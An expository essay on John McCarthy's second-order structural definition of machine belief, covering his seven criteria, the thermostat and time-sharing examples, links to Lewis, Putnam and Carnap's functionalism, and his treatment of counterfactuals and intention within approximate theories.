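# Second-order structural definitions of belief and intention, and analytic functionalism

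## What it means to define a mental state by its structure

Defining a mental state by its structure means using internal states and their connections, not just behaviour, to specify what it is for a person, animal or machine to be in that state. The American philosopher David Lewis developed such a method for human minds between 1966 and 1972. A few years later, John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a founder of artificial intelligence, developed another for machines.

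*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) discusses a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer's time and storage among many users. When a user complains that the system will not run his program, the person looking for the fault might guess that the system believes the user doesn't want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota of computer resources, or that his program needs something unavailable. McCarthy remarks that one can often test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside. If the guess about the quota is right, we still need to explain what makes it true that the system believes the quota is used up, since the sentence "his quota is used up" may appear nowhere in the computer's memory.

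Any structural definition raises two questions. The first is whether it applies to almost everything, so that a stone or a bucket of water also has beliefs. A definition that nearly every system meets is trivial and would explain nothing about the time-sharing system in particular. The second is how much structure a state needs before it counts as a belief. A single number in an accounting file might be enough, or a belief might require reasoning, goals and much else.

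McCarthy grants that someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does without using the word "belief", but he still gives reasons for using it. The program's state at a given moment usually can't be inspected, a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and a fault is often easiest to identify as a false belief. He calls all his reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what people can find out. They show why it is useful to say that a program has beliefs, but he needed a definition to explain what makes it correct.

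### Machine states

A machine state is everything about a machine's internal condition at one moment that, together with the next input, determines what the machine does next. A computer's state includes the contents of its memory and its current place in the program. Ten bits of memory alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, and a real computer has far more possible states than anyone could list.

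A machine table sets out, for each state and each input, the output and the next state. Here is one for an imaginary program that allows a single user two runs a day:

| State | User asks to run | Midnight |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | run the job, go to S1 | stay in S2 |
| S1 | run the job, go to S0 | go to S2 |
| S0 | refuse, stay in S0 | go to S2 |

Nothing in the table mentions quotas, but a reader can work out from the pattern of transitions that S0 is the state in which the user has no runs left. So S0 is the natural candidate for the belief that the quota is used up.

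The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that mental states are machine states of this sort, usually defined by a table that gives probabilities instead of fixed transitions. One difficulty is that a machine state is a total state. A time-sharing system keeps records on many users at once, so each state corresponds to many beliefs, and a huge number of different states share the belief about one user's quota. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this is why most later philosophers in Putnam's tradition chose another way to identify mental states. McCarthy kept total states but dropped the idea that each one is a single belief. His belief predicate, B(s,p), specifies for each machine state s and sentence p whether the machine believes p in s, so the machine can believe many sentences in one state.

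### Behaviour and internal state

A behavioural definition of a mental state refers to what a system does or would do, while a structural definition refers to its internal state. Logical behaviourists held that every statement about the mind means the same as a statement about dispositions to behave, so "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. By this kind of definition, the time-sharing system believes that a user's quota is used up if it would refuse to run that user's job.

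Defining mental states by behaviour is attractive because it avoids claims about hidden internal states that may turn out not to exist, and makes it easy to explain how people learn to apply mental words to one another. McCarthy objects mainly that one mental state can stop another from showing in behaviour. For example, he writes, he may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. A machine's behaviour can also fail to reflect its beliefs. A system might record that a quota is exhausted but run the job anyway because the user is the operator, or it might refuse a job only because a tape drive is broken.

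The behaviourist can add that the man would call you thick-headed *if he were not being polite*. But politeness is a mental matter too, so it needs its own behavioural definition, which will probably mention what the polite person believes. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, pointed out that a behaviourist may define mental states by one another only if the cross-references can in principle be eliminated, which requires some order in which the states can be defined one after another. He also thought that no behavioural definition could cover a perfect actor who pretends to have an experience, or a total paralytic who has an experience and cannot show it. Lewis stipulates that the pretence or the paralysis will last for life whatever happens, so even facts about what the actor would do in other circumstances cannot distinguish him from someone who really has the experience.

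Lewis rejected some of behaviourism, but he thought the behaviourists had discovered that the link between an experience and its usual causes and effects is partly a matter of what the word for that experience means. He therefore defined an experience as the state that *typically* has those causes and effects, which can include other experiences. An actor or a paralytic is an untypical case, so neither is a counterexample to the definition.

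McCarthy also gives two arguments from computing. In the first, a determined behaviourist tries to understand an electronic computer by defining each of its qualities through behaviour. McCarthy claims that the behaviourist would get nowhere until he postulated a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure all together and compared the predictions with experiment. McCarthy calls the second argument the "argument from design" and the clincher for AI. Programmers build certain mental qualities into a program to get a certain behaviour, but those qualities are only one of many ways to get it, and the program doesn't always behave as intended. He concludes that the quality and the behaviour must be different things. This argument describes correctly how programmers talk about their work, but it assumes that what they built deserves a mental name, which a sceptic about machine beliefs denies.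 The politeness case is the better argument because it starts from a belief that nobody disputes.

McCarthy also cited the German-American logician Rudolf Carnap in support. In *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, Carnap (1955) asked how an investigator could find the intension of a word for a given speaker, meaning the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Carnap described two ways to find out whether a thing has a disposition. To learn whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate from 10 miles an hour, one can drive it and watch, or study the motor and calculate. He then imagined a robot that answers questions about whether a word fits an object. An investigator who has the robot's blueprint can calculate its answers without running it, including its answer to a unicorn, which nobody could show it. Carnap judged this "method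 of structure analysis" more powerful than the behaviouristic one wherever an investigator can apply it.

McCarthy read Carnap's robot example as making a point similar to his own, which is partly right. But for Carnap, driving the car and studying the motor are two ways to establish the same disposition. The intension of the robot's word is still a matter of how the robot would answer, and the blueprint is evidence of that. McCarthy wanted internal structure in the definition itself, so Carnap's example supports him only on method.

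### First-order and second-order predicates

A predicate is an expression that is true of some things and false of others. "Is red" is true of ripe tomatoes and false of lemons. Logicians call it a first-order predicate because it applies to individual things. "Is a colour" is a second-order predicate because it applies to properties, not to the things that have them. It is true of red and yellow, but not of any tomato. Someone can know what it takes to be a colour without having a complete list of colours, and can use that knowledge to judge whether a shade they have never seen is a colour.

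The same distinction gives two ways to define belief. For the imaginary quota program, we can stipulate that the machine believes "the quota is used up" in S0 and in no other state. This is a first-order structural definition, which assigns beliefs directly to the internal states of a system. McCarthy thought that anyone who knew a machine's structure could give such a definition for that one machine, but he doubted that anyone could give one for machines in general. The definition above, for example, would be useless for a quota program with forty states, none of them called S0.

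A second-order structural definition is a set of criteria, written β(W,M,B), for judging whether B is a good belief predicate for machine M in world W. It applies to belief predicates as "is a colour" applies to red and yellow. "Second-order" does not refer to beliefs about beliefs, which McCarthy treated separately and called introspection.

### Functionalism and its kinds

The quota program with forty states is a small example of multiple realizability, the principle that quite different internal arrangements can amount to the same mental state. Lewis explained the underlying idea with a bicycle lock. To understand what being unlocked is, a person only needs to know that setting the combination typically causes it and that it typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Someone who looks inside may find a row of slotted discs and discover that the alignment of the slots has exactly those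 causes and effects. For these locks, then, being unlocked is having the slots in line. A lock of another make might have no discs and still be locked or unlocked in the same sense.

Functionalism applies this to minds. It is the view that a state is a mental state of a given kind because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a deliberately crude theory of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the pain to stop. Pain also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire prevents it. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays this role in humans and some silicon state plays it in a Martian, both can be in pain.

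Functionalists disagree about where the description of a mental state's role should come from. Analytic functionalists take it from the common-sense meaning of mental words. They translate ordinary statements about a mental state using platitudes, which are claims about the state that nearly everyone accepts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to say that Blanca wants some coffee is to say, roughly, that she will tend to order a cup when someone offers her one, unless she has a stronger desire to avoid coffee. A logical behaviourist could not include the "unless" clause, because it mentions another desire.

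Psychofunctionalists take the roles from scientific psychology instead. They can include states that no one would think of without experiments, such as the decay of memory traces, and leave out everyday notions for which researchers find no evidence.

Each choice has drawbacks. Platitudes may be so undemanding that systems without minds satisfy them, and the philosopher Ned Block suggested the economy of Bolivia as an example. Scientific roles may be so detailed that only creatures very like humans can fill them, a fault Block called chauvinism. If the science also departs far from common sense, critics object that the psychofunctionalist is no longer talking about belief or pain. The choice matters a lot for machines, because a computer could fill the common-sense role of a belief while processing information in a way that no human brain does. Only an analytic functionalist could then be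 confident that it believes anything. McCarthy did not use these labels, but he considered a belief predicate "good" if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, which puts him nearer the common-sense side.

Functionalists also disagree about what pain itself is, once its role is clear. Role functionalists identify pain with the general property of being in some state that plays the role, a property that humans and Martians can share. Realizer functionalists identify it with the particular state that plays the role, as Lewis identified being unlocked with the alignment of the slots. On their view, human pain and Martian pain may be different states, but they can more easily explain how a pain can cause a wince, since the nerve fibres plainly can cause one.

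### From Ramsey to McCarthy

The logical technique behind Lewis's method is older than functionalism. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set it out in "Theories", written in 1929, where he replaced the theoretical terms of a scientific theory with variables. Carnap presented the same idea as his own at a conference in Los Angeles in 1955, but later found that he had underlined the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book (Psillos 2000, *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*). Carnap's essay with the robot also appeared in 1955, and McCarthy knew it from the 1956 edition of *Meaning and Necessity*. Putnam compared minds with machines in papers of 1960 and 1967. Lewis published his argument from causal roles in 1966, and two years later the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong defined a mental state as primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Lewis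 (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, then joined causal roles to Ramsey's technique. McCarthy (1976) used both the belief predicate and β in a draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* dated 29 April, and added a note to the word "new": "Novelty is not absolutely guaranteed." In a further draft that December, McCarthy (1976) called the ascription of mental qualities to machines "correct and useful" if done conservatively. He had changed this to "sometimes correct" by March 1979, when Stanford's AI laboratory issued the paper as a memo. In the 1979 text he credits a 1970 paper by Putnam with proposing what amount to second-order definitions of psychological properties. He thought Armstrong's programme sound but Armstrong's methods too weak even for the properties of computer programs. His reference list includes Lewis's book on counterfactuals but neither of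 Lewis's papers on mental states.

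## McCarthy's second-order definition of belief

McCarthy reached his definition of belief in three steps. He first considered a predicate for one machine, then a predicate for all machines, and finally criteria for judging predicates.

### From one machine to any machine

For a single machine, the belief predicate B(s,p) can be little more than a list. The imaginary quota program believes "the user has two runs left" in S2, "the user has one run left" in S1 and "the quota is used up" in S0, and believes nothing else. McCarthy called this kind of definition ad hoc because it depends on knowing how that particular machine works.

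The sentences come from a language L, which the person describing the machine chooses for convenience. The machine need not store any sentences. McCarthy wanted to be able to talk about the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems without assuming that they use English. He pointed out that someone writing in English could report a system's beliefs in French sentences. For AI work, he recommended leaving out of L the paradoxical self-references that the logician Richard Montague had studied in 1963. By 1979 he had come to think that the objects of belief are propositions, the things that sentences express, but he kept to sentences in the paper because nothing in it depended on the choice.

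The second step is a general predicate, B(W,M,s,p), which is true when machine M, situated in world W, believes p in state s. The same formula would apply to every machine, so given a full description of any thermostat, time-sharing system or brain, we could use it to identify directly which states are which beliefs. McCarthy thought such a definition impossible. A plausible reason is that the same pattern of bits may record a quota in one program and a date in another, depending on how the rest of each program uses it. This doesn't prove that the predicate is impossible, though, because the formula includes M and could in principle take the rest of the program into account.

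McCarthy had no proof either, but he hoped that logicians would find a theorem showing that some second-order definitions cannot be reduced to first-order ones. He also conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing the mind to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that mental concepts need second-order definitions. His main example was the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1973 argument that we could not define the mental qualities of an artificial man in physical terms even if we knew his physical structure in detail. McCarthy thought Davidson had shown only that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions.

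The third step is β(W,M,B), the criteria for a good belief predicate. A good predicate has to agree with our ideas of what M would believe, but the beliefs it ascribes need not be true. Suppose a time-sharing system has recorded ten hours of use for Ann, who has used only one. A good belief predicate will ascribe to the system the false belief that Ann's quota is used up, because that belief explains why the system keeps denying her access.

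"Our ideas of what M would believe" are the ideas of people who can already use the word "believe". The criteria are meant to spell those ideas out, much as a grammar spells out the judgement of native speakers, and McCarthy said it would be bad if they allowed ascriptions that differed widely from our intuitions. This isn't a vicious circle, but it means that β cannot persuade someone whose intuition is that no machine believes anything.

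McCarthy regarded logicians' existing axioms for belief as partial second-order definitions. An axiom such as "whoever believes two statements also believes their conjunction" rules out some belief predicates without identifying any internal state as a belief. β is meant to constrain belief predicates in the same way, but more completely.

### The seven criteria

McCarthy writes Bel(s) for the set of sentences that the machine believes in state s according to B. He gives seven criteria for B. In the examples below, Ann is again a user of an imaginary time-sharing system.

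1. Bel(s) should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. If the system believes that Ann's quota is used up and that nobody without quota may run a job, B should also ascribe the belief that Ann may not run a job. McCarthy does not ask for every consequence. If he did, a machine that believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe all the theorems too.

2. Bel(s) should change in a reasonable way over time. New beliefs should follow from old ones, logically or plausibly, or else come in as communications or as observations of the environment. They should not change too quickly. B does well if the belief that Ann's quota is used up appears when she finishes her last run, and badly if it comes and goes a thousand times a second while she is at lunch.

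3. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy concedes that in logic a set of sentences is either consistent or not, with no degrees in between, but he expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to people and machines. If the billing file shows Ann over her quota and the scheduling file shows her under it, we may have to ascribe both beliefs. He wants at least some areas of belief to be free of contradiction, especially purely analytic beliefs, whose truth depends only on what words mean.

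4. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". The more of the machine's behaviour B explains in this way, the better, and B should also treat internal changes as changes of belief where that is reasonable. If the system has the goal of keeping everyone within quota and believes that Ann has exceeded hers, we can understand why it refuses her job.

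5. What the machine asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. If the system prints "quota exhausted", it should believe that the quota is exhausted. If its managers have programmed it to print "system busy" whenever a student logs in, B will need to include a deceptive goal. Ideally B will explain every communication as a way of furthering some goal.

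6. Sometimes B should include introspective beliefs, meaning beliefs about the machine's own mental state. McCarthy's examples are the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston and the belief that it doesn't know what it wants in a certain situation. Elsewhere in the paper he counts it as a simple form of introspection when a program checks whether it has some piece of information and, if not, asks for it.

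7. B should be economical. It should ascribe few beliefs, and they should change as little as possible from state to state, as long as B still accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes. If one predicate explains how the system treats Ann and another explains it equally well but adds the belief that Paris is in France, the first is better. McCarthy also prefers a predicate that applies to a family of machines to one that applies to a single machine.

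Only the economy criterion has a part that McCarthy states in symbols. Take two belief predicates B₁ and B₂ such that

∀s∀p (B₁(s,p) → B₂(s,p)), but not conversely.

B₂ then ascribes every belief that B₁ ascribes and at least one more. If B₁ accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B₂ accounts for, McCarthy prefers B₁. He says this rule ensures that we ascribe no beliefs to stones that don't change or behave. Any predicate that ascribes beliefs to such a stone contains the empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs in any state. The stone has no state changes or outputs to explain, so the empty predicate accounts for just as much, and the rule favors it. Neither the April 1976 draft nor the December draft includes this rule or mentions stones. In the April draft, McCarthy asked only in general terms for few and stable beliefs.

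Even the exact rule relies on an undefined phrase, "accounts for". Physics can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs. If that kind of explanation counted, the rule would select the empty predicate for every machine, not just for stones. "Accounts for" must therefore mean explaining behaviour by means of the ascribed beliefs and goals. The rule also compares two predicates only when one contains the other. When neither does, we have only the general preference for fewer and more stable beliefs.

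The other criteria depend on expressions such as "sufficiently obvious", "reasonable" and "somewhat rational". The introspection criterion is hardly a test, because it allows for introspective beliefs without saying when a machine must have them. The assertion criterion is close to exact, but only after we have decided which of the machine's outputs are assertions and what they mean. McCarthy also gives no rule for weighing the criteria when they conflict. For example, adding an obvious consequence to Bel(s) helps B meet the first criterion but may count against it on economy, since the extra belief may explain nothing new.

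McCarthy thought that further work would make the criteria somewhat more precise without limiting where they apply, but he wanted them to stay rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in a family of cases. A rule that fixed exactly how many consequences a believer must draw might suit an adult human and exclude a dog. He said that vagueness would be bad if widely different ascriptions to the same machine all met the criteria, but he doubted that this would happen with systems of practical interest. If it did, he argued, we would be unable to settle what our own acquaintances believe. But people can talk to us and mostly share our interests, so our success in settling what they believe is much weaker evidence about simple machines.

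McCarthy thought that an AI program that reasons about what others believe has to contain a definite set of axioms for belief, even if our general idea of belief does not fit any single set.

### What the machine believes when several predicates pass

β judges whole predicates, so it doesn't directly answer a question such as "Does the system believe that Ann's quota is used up?" McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes p in state s if all the "reasonably good" belief predicates agree that it does. If β is the test for being reasonably good, we can write the rule as:

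M believes p in s if and only if ∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p)).

Suppose two predicates pass the test for the time-sharing system. Both ascribe the belief that Ann's quota is used up, but only one also ascribes the belief that she is a student. By McCarthy's rule, the system believes that her quota is used up and does not believe that she is a student. He calls the result the "intersection" of the reasonably good predicates.

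The rule fails when no predicate passes. Every passing predicate then trivially ascribes p, whatever p is, so the machine would believe everything. McCarthy noted that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that any predicate meets the criteria, or that only one does. The rule therefore needs an extra condition that at least one predicate passes.

Given W, M, s and p, the formula determines whether the machine believes p. The general predicate B(W,M,s,p), which McCarthy thought impossible, was supposed to do the same. But the formula does this by quantifying over all possible belief predicates for the machine. So what McCarthy thought impossible must be a general definition of belief that doesn't quantify over belief predicates in this way.

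Another difficulty is that the intersection may not itself be a good belief predicate. Suppose one good predicate explains a refusal by the belief that Ann is over quota, and another explains it by the belief that she doesn't want to run. The beliefs they share may not explain the refusal. The rule works well only if the good predicates are nearly the same, as McCarthy expected them to be.

McCarthy supported this expectation with an analogy to cryptography. To solve a cryptogram, we guess what kind of cipher it uses and what parts of the text mean, and we stop when we have a cipher system that would produce the cryptogram from a plausible message. We never prove that the solution is unique, but two different solutions are almost never found except for very short cryptograms. In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of encipherment and B to the particular system used. He likewise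 thought we would rarely be able to prove that only one B satisfies β, but he did not expect to find two.

Very short cryptograms are an exception because more than one key can fit them. If each letter stands for another letter, a three-letter cryptogram could mean "cat" or "dog", but a whole page will normally make sense in only one way, because every extra word has to fit the same key. Similarly, we should expect a thermostat, with its handful of states, to allow more rival ascriptions than a time-sharing system with thousands of users.

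McCarthy also described a case that would be a good test of the criteria, because we know the right answer in advance. In 1959 he had proposed a program that would store its information as sentences in memory, draw conclusions from them and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals. We would hope that β approves a predicate on which the program believes the stored sentences. He admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if β approved an entirely different set of beliefs just as much.

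### The thermostat

McCarthy chose the thermostat because it is so simple that we can see everything involved in ascribing beliefs to it. He agreed that nobody needs beliefs to understand how a thermostat works, and admitted that he called the ascription legitimate partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and turns it off when the room is a degree above. With the dial at 20 °C, his belief predicate looks like this:

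| Temperature at the thermostat | Belief | Signal to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | "The room is too cold" | turn the heat on |
| between 19 and 21 °C | "The room is OK" | none |
| 21 °C or above | "The room is too hot" | turn the heat off |

The 1979 version also gives the thermostat a goal, "The room should be OK", which is missing from the December 1976 draft. McCarthy ascribes nothing else to the thermostat, and holds that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on, what the weather is like or who won the battle of Waterloo. He also sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

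McCarthy briefly compared this predicate with his criteria and was satisfied, but it fits them less well than he suggests. He found no reasoning in the thermostat, so it does poorly on the criterion of obvious consequences. "The room is not too hot" follows obviously from "The room is too cold", yet it is not among the three beliefs. It is presumably left out for economy, since adding it would explain nothing more. The thermostat does better on the criterion of reasonable change, because its beliefs come from observation and a room's temperature usually changes slowly.

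McCarthy wrote that the three beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. He was right that they are consistent, because the predicate ascribes only one of them in any state. But they aren't independent in the usual sense, since a room that is too cold cannot also be too hot.

The criterion about goals is harder for the thermostat to meet. McCarthy is right that the thermostat's beliefs lead to action in accordance with its goal. But the criterion requires a machine to do what it *believes* will achieve its goals, and the thermostat has no belief that signalling the furnace will warm the room. We could add that belief, but then the thermostat would have more than the three beliefs McCarthy allows. Otherwise we have to read the criterion more weakly, so that a machine only needs to act in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. McCarthy seems to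 have used this weaker reading without saying so. A smaller problem is that he counts goals as beliefs, which gives the thermostat four beliefs rather than three.

For assertions, the result depends on how we interpret the thermostat's signal. McCarthy first describes the thermostat as sending the furnace a message that the room is too cold, which would be an assertion that matches its belief. A paragraph later he says that it communicates only commands, in which case there are no assertions to check. The thermostat has no introspective beliefs, so it doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. McCarthy's popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) adds that it doesn't believe it is a thermostat.

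The three-belief predicate is more economical, but McCarthy also considered a slightly more complex one, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which was better. The second is more useful for discussing errors in the thermometer, because it lets us say that the thermostat believes it is 17 °C when it is really 21 °C.

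These two predicates also show how the rule about agreement depends on the other criteria. Suppose both are reasonably good, and that in some state the first ascribes only "The room is too cold" while the second ascribes only "The temperature is 17 °C" and "The temperature should be 20 °C". They have no sentence in common, so by McCarthy's rule the thermostat believes nothing. If the second predicate also ascribes the obvious consequence "The room is too cold", the two agree on that sentence and the thermostat believes it.

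McCarthy concluded that ascribing beliefs to one thermostat has only modest intellectual benefit. The benefit is greater for thermostats as a class. One thermostat may use a two-metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs describe both. This is why he preferred predicates that apply to a family of machines.

McCarthy then imagined that someone had cut the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat's state still changes with the temperature but no longer affects the heating, so the criterion about goals gives us no reason to ascribe anything to it. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so could help someone repair it. His "excuse", as he called it, was that our language lets us distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts.

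This answer is sensible, but we can call the system broken only if we have some idea of what it is for or how it normally works, and none of the seven criteria covers that. If the same parts had come together in the same arrangement by accident, the result would not be broken. So whether the three beliefs satisfy β may depend on how we classify the machine as well as on its present structure. McCarthy could reply that the predicate applies to the whole family of thermostats, including damaged ones, but we would still have to decide which objects belong to the family.

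### How beliefs help with programs and repairs

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. He thought ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

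McCarthy's best example of the usefulness of ascribing beliefs was a time-sharing system. Such systems often stayed in service for years while people made continual small changes, and the person correcting an error had often not helped write the original program. When the system won't run a program for a user named Ann, each guess about what it believes suggests a test that a repairer can do before reading any code. If the system believes that she has just run, the problem should go away after a while, unless the belief is stuck. If it believes that she has used up her quota, the account records should show a low balance, and raising the quota should help. If it believes that her program needs a tape drive that is unavailable, a program that doesn't need the drive should run. Once the repairer has identified the false belief, they have to read only enough of the system's code to find out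 how it represents that belief and what caused it.

Mental words can also help show that a fault has nothing to do with beliefs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had *tried* to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. The system did not know that it had failed, so it could not report the fault or work around it. The family instead turned everything off until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

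McCarthy gave several more reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have the complete listing. We may be able to derive general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish, such as that the system never runs a job for anyone it believes to be over quota. The program's beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than its code, and they are probably close to what the designer had in mind. In 1979 he added that the difference between two programs may be best expressed as a difference in their beliefs, a reason that appears in neither 1976 draft.

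McCarthy compared this with the way engineers describe computers at several levels. Transistors make up logical elements, which make up a machine that obeys instructions, and programmers write in languages that hide the instructions. At each level, the user can ignore the level below because the higher-level description completely determines what will happen. But he warned that mental descriptions of people are always highly incomplete, so we can't fully predict behaviour from them even if the underlying mechanism is deterministic. Ann's repairer may correctly identify what the system believes and still not know exactly when it will run her next job.

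McCarthy used a thought experiment to argue that we would need beliefs even if we knew enough physics. It is set in Life, an endless grid of squares invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each square is either on or off and changes according to a simple rule about its eight neighbours. Conway and the programmer Bill Gosper showed that patterns in Life can act as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined robots made of such patterns that know the rule and the starting position of their whole world. They could simulate its history, but the simulation would run more slowly than the world and never catch up with the present. No faster method could work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own action and then do something else.

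McCarthy claimed that a robot that has to compete or cooperate with others in this world will need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them, though he didn't know how to prove it mathematically. His argument shows that even a robot with complete knowledge of physics would need shortcuts, but not that those shortcuts have to be beliefs and goals. To support that further claim, we have to rely on how well such descriptions work for people and programs.

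The same need arises for ordinary programs. A program that plans trips has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers to decide whom to ask. McCarthy thought it might even have to ascribe a passive form of knowledge to books.

### How far McCarthy stood behind the definition

McCarthy became more careful about his claims between 1976 and 1979. In the 1979 abstract, he weakened "correct" to "sometimes correct", but he also added that ascription is "sometimes necessary to express what is known about" a machine's state. This addition is a stronger claim about some cases, where we would have no other way to express what we know. He revised the introduction in a similar way, from saying that a practical theory of behaviour may require mental qualities to saying that we may need them to express "reasonably briefly" what we know about a machine in a particular situation.

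The definition of belief itself changed less. McCarthy called it "deliberately imprecise" in April 1976 and "approximate" from December. He also weakened one criterion over those months. In the April draft, he said that a machine's communications should generally be ones it believes will achieve its goals. In the later versions, he said only that we will be most satisfied with B if B can explain the communications that way.

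McCarthy also warned in 1979 that the paper was exploratory and that any axioms in it were illustrative, not a serious proposal for AI or philosophy. He regretted this because AI programs would need formal axioms, and because without them readers would argue about whether he had described mental qualities correctly instead of studying the formal properties of his theories. He hoped for a situation like that in the foundations of mathematics, where technical work on classical and intuitionist theories and their relationship had largely replaced the argument about which point of view to take. The seven criteria are therefore best read as a sketch of what β should contain. If a machine met them all but plainly had no beliefs, that would be a reason to revise the list, but it would not yet show that second-order definition is the wrong method.

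By 1983 McCarthy was more willing to drop the word "definition". *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* explains that in general we can't define mental concepts, because they form a system that we fit as a whole to what we observe, much as physicists use "electron" and "quark" in a complicated theory without defining them separately. In *Ascriptionism*, a note from December of that year, McCarthy (1983) proposed that belief is best studied as something that people and computer programs ascribe to others to understand their behaviour. He contrasted this with the usual search for a sentence of the form "P believes p if and only if ...", and thought that much of philosophers' and psychologists' work on mental qualities was unlikely to lead to much understanding.

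## Intention and definitions that hold only within an approximate theory

The criteria in β were for belief, whereas intention and deliberate action depend on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. McCarthy therefore proposed to define such concepts relative to an approximate theory. This is a simplified theory of a system, within which a concept has a definite meaning that it may lack outside. Scientists already define most of their concepts as parts of theories, and accept a theory if it fits many observations. McCarthy added that some common-sense concepts have meaning only in their theory, and that nobody can make them more precise than the theory permits.

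### The detailed theory and the approximate one

The detailed theory T has a state s, which for a time-sharing system could be the value of every bit in the computer's memory. The approximate theory T′ has a simpler state s′, which might have just three components: whether Ann is over quota, whether the tape drive she needs is free, and whether the system intends to run her job.

McCarthy connects the theories with two relations. atp(s,T′) means that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and corr(s,s′) means that s′ corresponds to s. He requires that

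∀s (atp(s,T′) → ∃s′ corr(s,s′)).

Whenever T′ applies, then, some simple state corresponds to the detailed one. Our T′ might apply while the program is running normally and stop applying when a power failure scrambles the memory. Certain quantities must also have the same value in both theories:

∀s∀s′ (corr(s,s′) → f₁(s) = f₁′(s′)).

If f₁ is the number of jobs now running, for example, both theories must give the same number.

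But T′ may contain further functions, such as g₁′, that match no function of s. Let g₁′ be what the system would do if its intention about Ann's job were the opposite. We can work this out in T′ by changing the third component, but in T we would have to decide which bits to change. The many candidates include a flag in Ann's record, her place in the queue and the instructions that read the flag, and each change could have different side effects. We could define a g₁ for T by choosing one, but McCarthy expected such definitions often to seem arbitrary, because people have only ever used the concept within T′. His two formulas allow for this mismatch because they provide a simple state for every detailed state to which T′ applies, but not a detailed state for every simple one.

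McCarthy thought that numerical approximation, as in physics, was a misleading model for definitions that hold only within an approximate theory. His later paper *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* gives a better one. In 1990 the United States wanted Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait, and people correctly inferred that it would act to bring this about. They didn't need to know which officials' wishes made up the wish of the United States.

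### How a counterfactual gets a truth value

McCarthy's numerical example is a theory with three quantities, x, y and z, and a fourth, u, that depends on them:

u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5.

At present x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. The sentence "If x were 2, then u would be 5" is true because, within the theory, changing x to 2 and leaving y and z at 1 gives f(2,1,1) = 5.

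This method requires the theory's states to form a Cartesian product, meaning that each state is a list of components and we can change one without changing the others. Outside the theory, the same sentence is open to dispute, even if u = f(x,y,z) is a law of nature. Someone might argue that if x were 2, y would be 3, so u would be f(2,3,1), which may not be 5. For instance, the function 2x + yz gives both of McCarthy's values, but it makes f(2,3,1) equal 7.

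The answer also depends on how we divide a state into components. In McCarthy (1977), *Explaining Counterfactuals with Cartesian Products*, the starting values are x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, and the sentence is "If y were 5, then f would be 7." It is true if f(1,5,3) = 7. Now suppose we replace z with z′ = z + y, which starts at 5. If we change y to 5 and keep z′ at 5, z becomes 0, so the sentence is true only if f(1,5,0) = 7.

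These numbers could describe Ann, who has one job waiting, has used two hours and has three left. Her quota, z′, is five hours. If she had used five hours, she would have none left, because we naturally hold her quota fixed and not her remaining time. Both sets of components describe her actual situation equally well, but only one gives the right counterfactual. McCarthy therefore needed a reason to prefer one set to another.

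McCarthy's everyday example is a conversation between two ski instructors who have seen a student fall. The first claims that the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The second thinks he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. McCarthy explains their agreement by saying that they share a theory of skiing, and that the question may have a rigorous answer within that theory.

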